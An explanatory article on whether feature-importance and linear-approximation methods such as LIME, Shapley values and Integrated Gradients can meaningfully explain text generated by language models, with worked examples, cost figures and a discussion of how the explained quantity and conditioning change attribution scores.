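# Whether feature importance and linear approximation can explain text generated by language models

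## How language models produce text, and what feature importance and linear approximation mean

Feature importance is a number that represents how much one input contributed to a predictive model's output. A linear approximation is a weighted sum used in place of a more complicated model near one particular set of input values. Its weights usually serve as the importance scores. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed both ideas for models that take a fixed list of measured quantities and return a single number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take a text of almost any length and return more text. Researchers disagree about whether the older ideas still have a definite meaning for language models, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two kinds of model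 work.

### A loan score

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 8 \times \text{missed payments}$$

where income is in thousands of dollars a year. Someone who earns 60,000 dollars and has missed two payments scores 20 + 30 − 16 = 34.

This model is easy to understand because each input is a quantity with a name and a unit. The bank can change one input and leave the other alone. With one missed payment instead of two, for example, the same person would score 42. The weight gives the effect for every applicant, since a missed payment lowers the score by eight points whether the person earns 30,000 or 300,000 dollars. This is an additive model, which means its output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each input. It has no interactions, which occur when two inputs together have an effect that differs from the sum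 of their separate effects.

Even here, "the importance of income" can mean several things. It can mean the weight, which is 0.5 but would shrink to 0.0005 if the bank recorded income in single dollars. It can also mean the weight times the value, which is 30 points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that practitioners regularly inspect such products when they debug linear models. A third meaning compares the applicant with a baseline, the reference input against which the bank measures contributions. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who earns 50,000 dollars, has missed one payment and scores 37. Income then contributes 0.5 × (60 − 50) = +5 and missed payments contribute −8. The sum, −3, is exactly the difference between the applicant's score of 34 and the average applicant's 37. These three numbers measure different things,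 but each is clearly defined and exact.

### From weights to approximations

Most useful models are not sums. Imagine a second lender that rates an applicant's income and repayment record separately and uses the smaller rating as the score, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$. An applicant with an income rating of 1 and a repayment rating of 3 scores 1, but the formula has no weights we could use to calculate how much of that score is due to income. A feature attribution method gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. The quantity it divides up, here the score, is called the explanation target. Attribution methods differ in what they use in place of the missing weights.

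The oldest replacement is the derivative. The gradient of $f$ at an input $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives, and the first-order Taylor approximation uses them as weights for small changes $\delta_i$:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\, \delta_i$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to image classifiers. It starts with a linear score, whose weights rank the pixels, and then replaces those weights with the derivative of the network's class score at one image. For the loan applicant, the gradient is (1, 0), so a slightly better income rating raises the score by the same amount, and a slightly better repayment record does not change it. The approximation is exact up to an income rating of 3 and wrong above that. At an income rating of 5, for example, it predicts a score of 5, but the lender would still give 3.

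A gradient can also be zero even when an input affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, dispenses with derivatives and needs only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For a document, the analyst makes many copies, deletes a random selection of words from each, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of each word. The linear model is a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the complex one on variations of a single input. Formally, LIME picks the surrogate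 $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z'$ records which words the copy $z$ retains, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of words in the surrogate small. Each word's coefficient is its importance score.

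Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside the training data. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME therefore exposed a defect in the classifier that was not apparent from its accuracy. The classifier took text as input, but its output was a single number. Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate is faithful to it. An analyst can at least measure the surrogate's error on the altered copies of the input.

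The second lender shows how such an error arises. Each rating is either present or set to zero, which makes four cases. The score is 1 when both ratings are present and 0 otherwise. A least-squares fit that weights the four cases equally gives each rating a coefficient of 1/2 and a constant of −1/4, so when both ratings are present the surrogate returns 3/4 instead of 1. No choice of coefficients and constant fits all four cases exactly, because the ratings interact.

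Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, now one of the standard attribution methods. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ stand for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are available. The share of feature $i$ is

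$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This amounts to adding the features one at a time, measuring how much the output changes when feature $i$ is added, and averaging that change over every possible order. If the applicant's income rating is added first, the score stays at zero because the repayment rating is still zero. Adding the repayment rating then raises the score to one. In the reverse order, the score rises only when income is added. Each rating therefore receives one half, and the shares add up to the score.

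Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with a certain set of properties. The shares must add up to the output, absent features must receive nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. For the bank's linear formula the shares are $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$ if the inputs are independent, which are the +5 and −8 from before. (Their corollary prints the formula's constant as the starting point. For the sum to come out right, the starting point has to be the average score.)

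The analyst still has to define $v(S)$, which the theorem leaves open. To leave income out, the analyst can fill in incomes from other applicants at random, or only from applicants with the same repayment record. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. An exact calculation can also take a lot of computation, because it runs through $2^d$ sets of features. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the weights force the surrogate to be exact for the complete input and the empty one. With those weights, the surrogate for the second lender has a constant of 0 and returns the correct score of 1.

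Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, goes back to derivatives but adds a baseline $x'$. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions satisfy an identity with the name completeness:

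$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The function that flattens at 1 has a gradient of 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a gradient of 0 along the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the full change in output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear.

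For the applicant with ratings 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, income is the smaller rating all along the line, so Integrated Gradients assigns the whole point to income and nothing to the repayment record. Shapley values split the point evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective", but they argue that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

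So the four tools divide a single point in two different ways, even for a simple function. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) explains why this can happen. Eight popular methods, including LIME, the regression form of SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure error. The paper also proves that no method is best in every neighbourhood. The neighbourhood doesn't matter for the bank's formula, because the weights are the same everywhere. When a model is nonlinear, the meaning of a score depends partly on the analyst's choice of neighbourhood or baseline. Sarpong and Commey say that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and want researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores.

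### How a language model produces one token

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the design. The steps below follow its version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and use the prompt "The applicant missed two" as an example.

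Software first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter's sample sentence, "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", is 36 tokens if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. Current systems use word fragments, with common words as tokens of their own. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model receives each token only as an index into the vocabulary, and a larger index does not mean a larger amount of anything.

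The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, in a table of numbers that training has adjusted. In the basic model of Vaswani and colleagues each embedding had 512 numbers. A second vector, which encodes the token's position, goes on top:

$$e_t = W_e[:, x_t] + W_p[:, t]$$

Without this addition the network could not distinguish one word order from another.

Next comes attention, the operation that combines information from different positions. Learned linear maps turn the vector at the current position into a query $q$, and turn the vector at each available position $t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The output is

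$$\sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to one, which makes the result a weighted average of the values. It resembles the bank's weighted sum in form, but the bank's weights stay put from one applicant to the next, and attention weights depend on the tokens in the text. An increase in one of them also takes something away from the others. In a model that writes text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

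A transformer layer runs several such operations in parallel, adds the result to the vector at each position, and passes that vector through a small feed-forward network, with steps in between that rescale the numbers. The model repeats this layer after layer. Finally it multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, and obtains a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits $\ell_j$ into probabilities:

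$$p_j = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

Suppose only three candidates have an appreciable chance of following "The applicant missed two": "payments" with a logit of 4, "deadlines" with 2 and "meetings" with 1. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Many attribution studies use logits or log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which can take any real value. For "payments", they are about 1.7. With only two options, the log-odds of one are its logit minus the other's. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference in its analysis of classifiers.

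The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, usually after adjusting them. To adjust them, it raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the most likely token almost certain. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "payments" from 0.84 to 0.98.

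If the draw yields "payments", the program appends it, and "The applicant missed two payments" becomes the input for the next step. At a temperature of 1, the draw has about a one in nine chance of yielding "deadlines" instead, and every later step would then start from a different text. The tokens the model has already written are called the generated prefix. The loop continues until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

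The probability of a complete answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If "last" follows "payments" with probability 0.3 and "year" follows "payments last" with probability 0.6, multiplying these by the probability of "payments" gives the continuation "payments last year" a probability of about 0.15. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per token. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, there are about 50 trillion possible three-token continuations, and the model assigns each a probability.

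### What differs from the loan model

The bank can raise income by one unit because it is a number, but the word "missed" is a discrete symbol, and the coordinates of its embedding vector have no names. Differentiating the output with respect to the embedding gives a gradient of several hundred numbers or more for each token. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) list several competing ways to reduce this gradient to one score, including its mean, two measures of its length, and its product with the embedding. They show that these scores, LIME, and raw attention weights give different explanations of one short sentence, even in a transformer with a single layer. It is also unclear what it means to vary a word slightly, and whether the points on a path between two embeddings correspond to any text.

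The bank's formula takes the same two inputs for every applicant, but a prompt may have five tokens or many thousands. To remove a missed payment from an applicant's record, the bank enters a smaller number. Removing the word "missed" from a prompt requires either deleting it, which shifts the position of everything after it, or replacing it with another token, which makes a different sentence. Can a neutral text serve as the baseline, as the average applicant does for the bank? Can separate contributions from words add up to the output of a network that works by averaging?

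The bank gets one score, but a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and an answer takes many steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token every time. Importance scores could therefore divide up the logit of a single token, the probability of the whole answer, or something the answer conveys, such as advice to refuse the loan. The generated prefix complicates the choice because its tokens are, as *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) puts it, "genuine inputs to the model". If a method gives most of the credit for "year" to "payments last", it may have explained the answer, or it may only have pointed to another part of the answer that needs explaining.

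## The case for treating a language model as a next-token classifier

The simplest way to keep the older methods is to explain one token at a time. Christoph Molnar, who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argues in the Mindful Modeler blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that a language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. GPT-5 has about 200,000 of them. His example is the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens long. The most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02 (a probability of 36%). The analyst picks "No" as the class to explain, uses its log-probability as the explanation target, and measures how it changes when the question is altered.

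This argument is strong because LIME and Shapley values require only a list of parts that the analyst can switch on and off, and one number to read after each change. The newsgroup classifier from the LIME paper met those conditions, and so does a language model once the analyst has chosen a token. The model computes the number before the program samples a token, so for a given text it does not depend on which token is drawn. The analyst can also choose a token the model did not write, such as "Yes", and ask which words counted against it.

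### A two-word example

Suppose a model reads a film review that consists of the words "not good", and the target is the log-probability that its next token is "negative". The analyst runs the model on all four combinations of the two words:

| Words present | Log-probability of "negative" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| "not" | −2 | 0.14 |
| "good" | −4 | 0.02 |
| both | −1 | 0.37 |

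There are two orders in which to add the words. "Not" raises the log-probability by 1 if it comes first (from −3 to −2) and by 3 if it comes second (from −4 to −1). "Good" lowers it by 1 if it comes first (from −3 to −4) and raises it by 1 if it comes second (from −2 to −1). The Shapley values are the averages:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 3) = 2, \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 1) = 0$$

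They add up to 2, which is the full rise from −3 to −1.

The zero means that adding "good" makes no difference on average over the two orders. A word with no effect on the model's output would also score zero, but deleting "good" from the full review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.37 to 0.14. The score is zero because the two words interact. Alone, "good" lowers the log-probability by 1 and the other word raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 2 instead of 0. Shapley values give each word half of that difference, and for "good" this +1 cancels its separate effect of −1.

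A linear surrogate gives the same answer here. An unweighted least-squares fit to the four cases has coefficients of 2 and 0 and a constant of −3.5. It misses every case by 0.5, and its R², the share of the variation it explains, is 0.8. So a surrogate can fit fairly well and still give a coefficient of zero to a word whose removal would cut the probability by more than half.

An ordinary sentiment classifier could have produced the same four numbers, so none of this is specific to language models. A defender of the classifier view can say that the zero is correct as an average, and that anyone interested in the interaction can calculate it from the same table.

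### From one token to a whole answer

For an answer of several tokens, Molnar explains "No" first, then appends it to the question and explains the comma that follows. The analyst varies only the question and leaves the "No" in place. With eight input tokens and six output tokens, the procedure looks like this:

| Output token | What the analyst varies | What stays fixed | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
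| 1 ("No") | 8 question tokens | nothing | 8 |
| 2 (",") | 8 question tokens | 1 answer token | 8 |
| 3 | 8 question tokens | 2 answer tokens | 8 |
| 4 | 8 question tokens | 3 answer tokens | 8 |
| 5 | 8 question tokens | 4 answer tokens | 8 |
| 6 | 8 question tokens | 5 answer tokens | 8 |
| Total | | | 48 |

If the analyst also scored the generated prefix, the later steps would have more inputs and the total would be 63.

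The columns also combine neatly. Since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, the score of question token $i$ for the whole answer is

$$\phi_i(\text{answer}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_i(y_t)$$

where $\phi_i(y_t)$ is its score for output token $t$. An analyst can go from the table to a single list of scores without any further approximation.

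Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe software from Meta that does this. The target is the log-probability of a chosen answer, and the user decides which pieces of the prompt count as features, so that "Palm Coast" can be one feature although it is several tokens. Their example prompt is "David lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", with "Dave" as the name in the results. For the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", they estimated these Shapley values by sampling:

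| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

A log-probability score of 1.08 means that the probability of golf is multiplied by about 2.9. Miglani and colleagues point out that the male name and pronoun raise the score for golf and lower it for cooking, which may reveal a bias in the model. Attribution is good for finding patterns like this, and the analyst can test this one directly by changing the name and pronoun and running the model again.

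The table also shows that summing a feature's scores over an answer can hide its effect on individual words. "Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both "golf" and "hiking", but its three scores add up to −0.07, the smallest total of the five features, so a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the city hardly mattered. "Lawyer" has the largest total, 0.59.

Importance scores also depend on the choice of method. Captum's tutorial describes a hypothetical model that predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. For someone who meets both conditions, removing one feature at a time does not change the prediction, so both features score zero. Shapley values would give each feature half the effect, because they include the case in which both are missing. The tutorial also applies Integrated Gradients to the prompt about Dave and the same continuation about golf,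 hiking and cooking. The most important token is "lives", which is hard to interpret as a reason for any of those hobbies.

A feature can be longer than a phrase, such as a whole example in a prompt. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four labelled film reviews as examples and asked it to classify a fifth, which was favourable. All four examples had negative Shapley values for the answer "Positive". The largest, −0.28, belonged to the only favourable example. A user who had expected that example to help could try the prompt without it.

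### When the log-probabilities are unavailable

Anyone who runs an open model can read its log-probabilities, but companies that sell access to their models often withhold them. Molnar reports that GPT-5 and Claude provide none, and that GPT-4 and Gemini provide them only for the most likely tokens. By late 2026, access had narrowed. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem in its own tokens before it answers. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, so this method cannot be used on the company's most capable models.

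Requests for log-probabilities may not work well even where a provider permits them. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They got log-probabilities for the token the model wrote, but requests for the alternatives often returned a server error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* on Google's forum, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the newer models. The reply was that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns them and that this is intentional.

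Reasoning models cause a second difficulty. Molnar's procedure holds the generated prefix fixed while the question changes, but an outside analyst cannot do this with OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI does not show users the reasoning tokens. These tokens, which can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, stay in the model's context and can affect the answer.

As a fallback, Molnar suggests recording only whether the model still produces the chosen token. This is much coarser than recording the token's probability. If removing a word lowers the probability of "No" from 36% to 30% and "No" is still the most likely token, the recorded effect is zero. The analyst could estimate the probability by running each prompt many times, but estimating a probability of 36% with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 90 runs.

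### Comparing whole answers

Another option is to give up probabilities and compare the texts themselves. Horovicz and Goldshmidt do this in *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024). They delete words from the prompt, let the model write a new answer, and measure how similar it is to the answer to the full prompt:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\ \text{TF-IDF}(r(N))\big)$$

Here $r(S)$ is the answer when the prompt contains only the words in $S$, and $r(N)$ is the original answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many texts. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when the texts have no words in common.

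A score now measures how much a word in the prompt helps to reproduce the vocabulary of the original answer, which can be very different from its effect on the answer's meaning. Suppose the original answer is "Approve the loan". With plain word counts, "Do not approve the loan" has a similarity of 0.77 to it, and "Accept her application" has a similarity of 0. A prompt word that reverses the decision could therefore score lower than one that only changes the phrasing. Random draws also complicate the scores, because two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers.

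The scores are not quite Shapley values either. The pseudocode averages the similarity over the sampled combinations that contain a word and subtracts the average over those that do not. This weights every combination equally, unlike the Shapley formula. If three words must all be present for the original answer to appear, and any other combination has a similarity of 0, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a difference in averages of 1/4. The method then normalises the scores, which corrects their total but generally not their proportions.

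To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for language models. A good method should give the inserted words less importance than the original ones. The difference in average importance was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked the model Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Random scores should show no difference on average, but their 0.017 is about as large as TokenSHAP's lead over them, and the results come without a margin of error. The test also assumes that the inserted words did not affect the answers. If one of them did, a high score for it would be correct.

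*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) applies the logic of LIME to whole answers. The method removes or replaces words in the prompt and calculates the Wasserstein distance between each new answer and the original. This is the least total movement needed to turn the words of one text into the words of the other. Moves between words of similar meaning are short, so this distance should handle paraphrases better than TF-IDF does. A weighted linear regression then predicts the distance from the words that remain in the prompt. A large coefficient means that removing the word changes the answer a lot, but it does not show in which direction.

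Dehghani and colleagues evaluated gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. To measure accuracy, they used ten prompts and variations of them, with 64 altered versions of each, and marked the keywords they considered critical, such as "meaning" and "life" in "What is the meaning of life?". The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a marked keyword scores higher than an unmarked word, was 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 and 0.88 for Claude 2.1. This shows that gSMILE's scores agree with what people expect to matter. If a model relied on an unexpected word, the figure would fall even if gSMILE had identified that word correctly.

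Their measure of faithfulness is weaker. They correlated these accuracy figures with the models' published benchmark results and obtained a coefficient of 0.994. But there are only three models, and two have almost identical values on both measures, so the correlation is close to a line through two points. Even a correlation across many more models would not establish faithfulness, because an explanation of a capable model can still be wrong.

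The fit of the linear surrogate is more informative. For "What is the meaning of life?", R² was about 0.7 for all three models with 32 altered prompts. With 256, it was 0.43 for GPT-3.5, 0.24 for Llama 3.1 and 0.27 for Claude 2.1. Dehghani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since prediction errors generally became smaller as R² fell. But the 256-prompt figures are based on more data, and in them a sum of separate word effects accounts for less than half of the variation in the answers. Even with an R² of 0.8, the fit for "not good" did not show the role of one of the two words.

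The scores were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The researchers appended one extra token to each of ten prompts and compared the important words before and after. The share of words important in both versions, out of all those important in either, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. The researchers acknowledge that minor edits to a prompt can change the answer disproportionately, which undermines the regression's assumption of local smoothness.

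### The number of calls

All these methods run the model repeatedly to explain a single output. Molnar estimates at least a couple of hundred calls for Shapley values. An exact calculation takes 2⁸ = 256 combinations for his eight-token question and 262,144 for an 18-token prompt. TokenSHAP samples a fixed share of the combinations, so the number of runs still grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. At a share of 10%, a 20-word prompt needs about 105,000 runs. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that much smaller samples gave similar scores as long as they included every version of the prompt with exactly one word missing. gSMILE took between two and just over six minutes per prompt with 60 altered versions, and some of its analyses used 1,024. Methods that look for interactions can need far more runs. *ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, reports that an earlier method, SPEX,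 needs tens of thousands.

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of using LIME on GPT-4o. With 1,000 altered prompts per explanation, explaining 50 examples takes 50,000 queries and costs more than 100 dollars. About two dollars per explanation may be acceptable for a disputed loan decision, but not for every message in a chat service.

Liu and colleagues propose explaining a cheaper model and using that explanation for the expensive one. They first test on a sample of inputs whether the cheap model's explanations predict the expensive model's behaviour at least 90% as well as its own explanations do. For each new input, they then check that both models give the same output. In tests on 12 models, the substitutes achieved over 90% of the original fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. The fidelity figure partly reflects the design, because the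 screening is meant to reject any substitute below 90%. The savings also depended on the task. With LIME and the best substitute, explaining GPT-4o became about five times cheaper for multiple-choice questions and about twelve times cheaper for short written answers, which Liu and colleagues scored by their similarity in meaning to the original answer.

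## The case that a score means nothing until the question is fixed

Molnar's procedure varies the question and keeps the generated prefix fixed, so only words in the question can receive scores. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) also explains a language model's output one token at a time, but it scores every earlier token, including those the model wrote. It repeatedly replaces 30% of the earlier tokens with guesses from a second model and records how far the probability of the chosen token falls. Both procedures treat each step as a classification and assign scores to words, but the two sets of scores measure different things.

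Giang Nguyen, a researcher at the company Guide Labs, built a general argument on this point in 2026. An ordinary classifier has one output and a fixed set of inputs, so it is usually clear what its scores explain. For generated text, Nguyen argues, scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five things, which together form an "Attribution Contract":

- the score, which is the number that the method divides up, such as a logit
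- the conditioning, which is whatever stays fixed while the inputs vary
- the output under explanation, which may be one token, a passage or the whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the eligible features, which are the parts of the input that can receive credit

The process matters because not every language model generates text from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, so each prediction may depend on words on either side of the blank.

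### One translation, three questions

If a model is given "The dog is black" and outputs "Le chien est noir", an analyst could set up the attribution in at least three ways.

| Setting | Number explained | What can receive credit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Logit of "noir" | The English sentence and "Le chien est" | Which of all the words so far favour "noir"? |
| Prompt-conditioned | Logit of "noir" | The English sentence | With "Le chien est" already written, which English words favour "noir"? |
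| Prompt-to-output | Log-probability of the whole French sentence | The English sentence | Which English words favour this translation? |

In the local setting, "chien" may get a high score because French adjectives agree with their nouns, and a feminine noun would require "noire". In the prompt-conditioned setting, "black" should get most of the credit, and "dog" may get very little because "chien" stays in place whatever the analyst does to "dog". In the prompt-to-output setting, "dog" should score highly because the model would be unlikely to write "chien" without it. So a low score for "dog" in the prompt-conditioned setting does not show that the word was unimportant to the translation.

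In the prompt-to-output setting, *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, looks for the parts of a supplied text that led a model to make a particular statement, to tell whether the statement is grounded in that text, misreads it or is made up. Nguyen places Captum mostly in the local setting and concludes that such methods are not really competitors, because they answer different questions. The classification is not always clean. The golf example from Miglani and colleagues scores a whole continuation and credits only the prompt, which makes it a prompt-to-output attribution.

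### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a company's annual report and writes "Profits fell because of a strike at the main plant", although the report mentions no strike. An analyst who wants to know where the claim came from calculates local scores for the last word, and most of the credit goes to "strike at the main". The scores may be correct, since "plant" is a likely word after that phrase, but they do not show which passage of the report, if any, led the model to mention a strike. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit that went to the model's own tokens as if it explained the output in terms of the prompt.

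Because of this mistake, a reader might take the high scores as a sign that the claim is well supported, when the model invented the support. A reader might also take the report's low scores as proof that it had no influence, when a sentence in it about labour costs could have led the model to write "strike" a few tokens earlier. To look for such a sentence, the analyst should explain the token "strike" itself and assign scores only to parts of the report.

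A doctoral thesis by Chuang presents Lookback Lens, which detects hallucinations from patterns in a model's attention to its context. Such a detector can warn that a statement is suspect, but finding the passage that prompted it is a separate task.

Nguyen measured how much credit goes to generated text in practice. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks. It answered 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token, with a zero vector as the baseline for every embedding. The average shares, ignoring signs, were as follows:

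| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Template tokens are the markers that format a conversation, and the system prompt contains standing instructions. Much of the template share falls on the marker at the start of the text, which attracts a lot of attention but has no content. Without the template tokens, the generated prefix accounts for 45% of the remaining credit and the question for 39%. These answers were short, so the prefix never had more than 15 tokens. In an essay, the prefix could well take a larger share.

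### Why the rankings change

Nguyen repeated the calculation with only the prompt eligible. The generated tokens kept their real embeddings at every point on the path from the baseline to the input, so their scores were exactly zero. This also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The Spearman rank correlation between the two orderings, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.63. On average, the two lists of the five most important prompt tokens shared just under three tokens.

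A small formula shows how this can happen. Let the logit be $ag + 0.7b$, where $a$ and $b$ stand for two prompt tokens and $g$ for a generated one, and let each go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. When all three move together, Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 to $a$, 0.5 to $g$ and 0.7 to $b$, so $b$ ranks above $a$. When $g$ stays at 1 throughout, $a$ receives 1 and $b$ still receives 0.7, so $a$ ranks above $b$. The ranking changes because $a$ affects the logit only in combination with $g$, and the two share the credit for that effect only if $g$ is also being scored.

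Nguyen also changed the number under explanation and left everything else as it was:

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

This is surprising at first, because all three numbers put the candidates for the next token in the same order. But an attribution depends on how the number changes with the input. For a token $j$ and an input coordinate $x_i$, the derivatives are

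$$\frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i} = p_j\, \frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first equation subtracts the average change in all the logits. In the loan example, "payments", "deadlines" and "meetings" had logits of 4, 2 and 1. A word in the prompt that added 1 to all three would score 1 for the logit of "payments" but 0 for its log-probability, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. A word that added 0.5 to "payments" alone would score 0.5 for the logit and about 0.10 for the log-probability. Which word is more important therefore depends on whether the score explains the logit or the log-probability.

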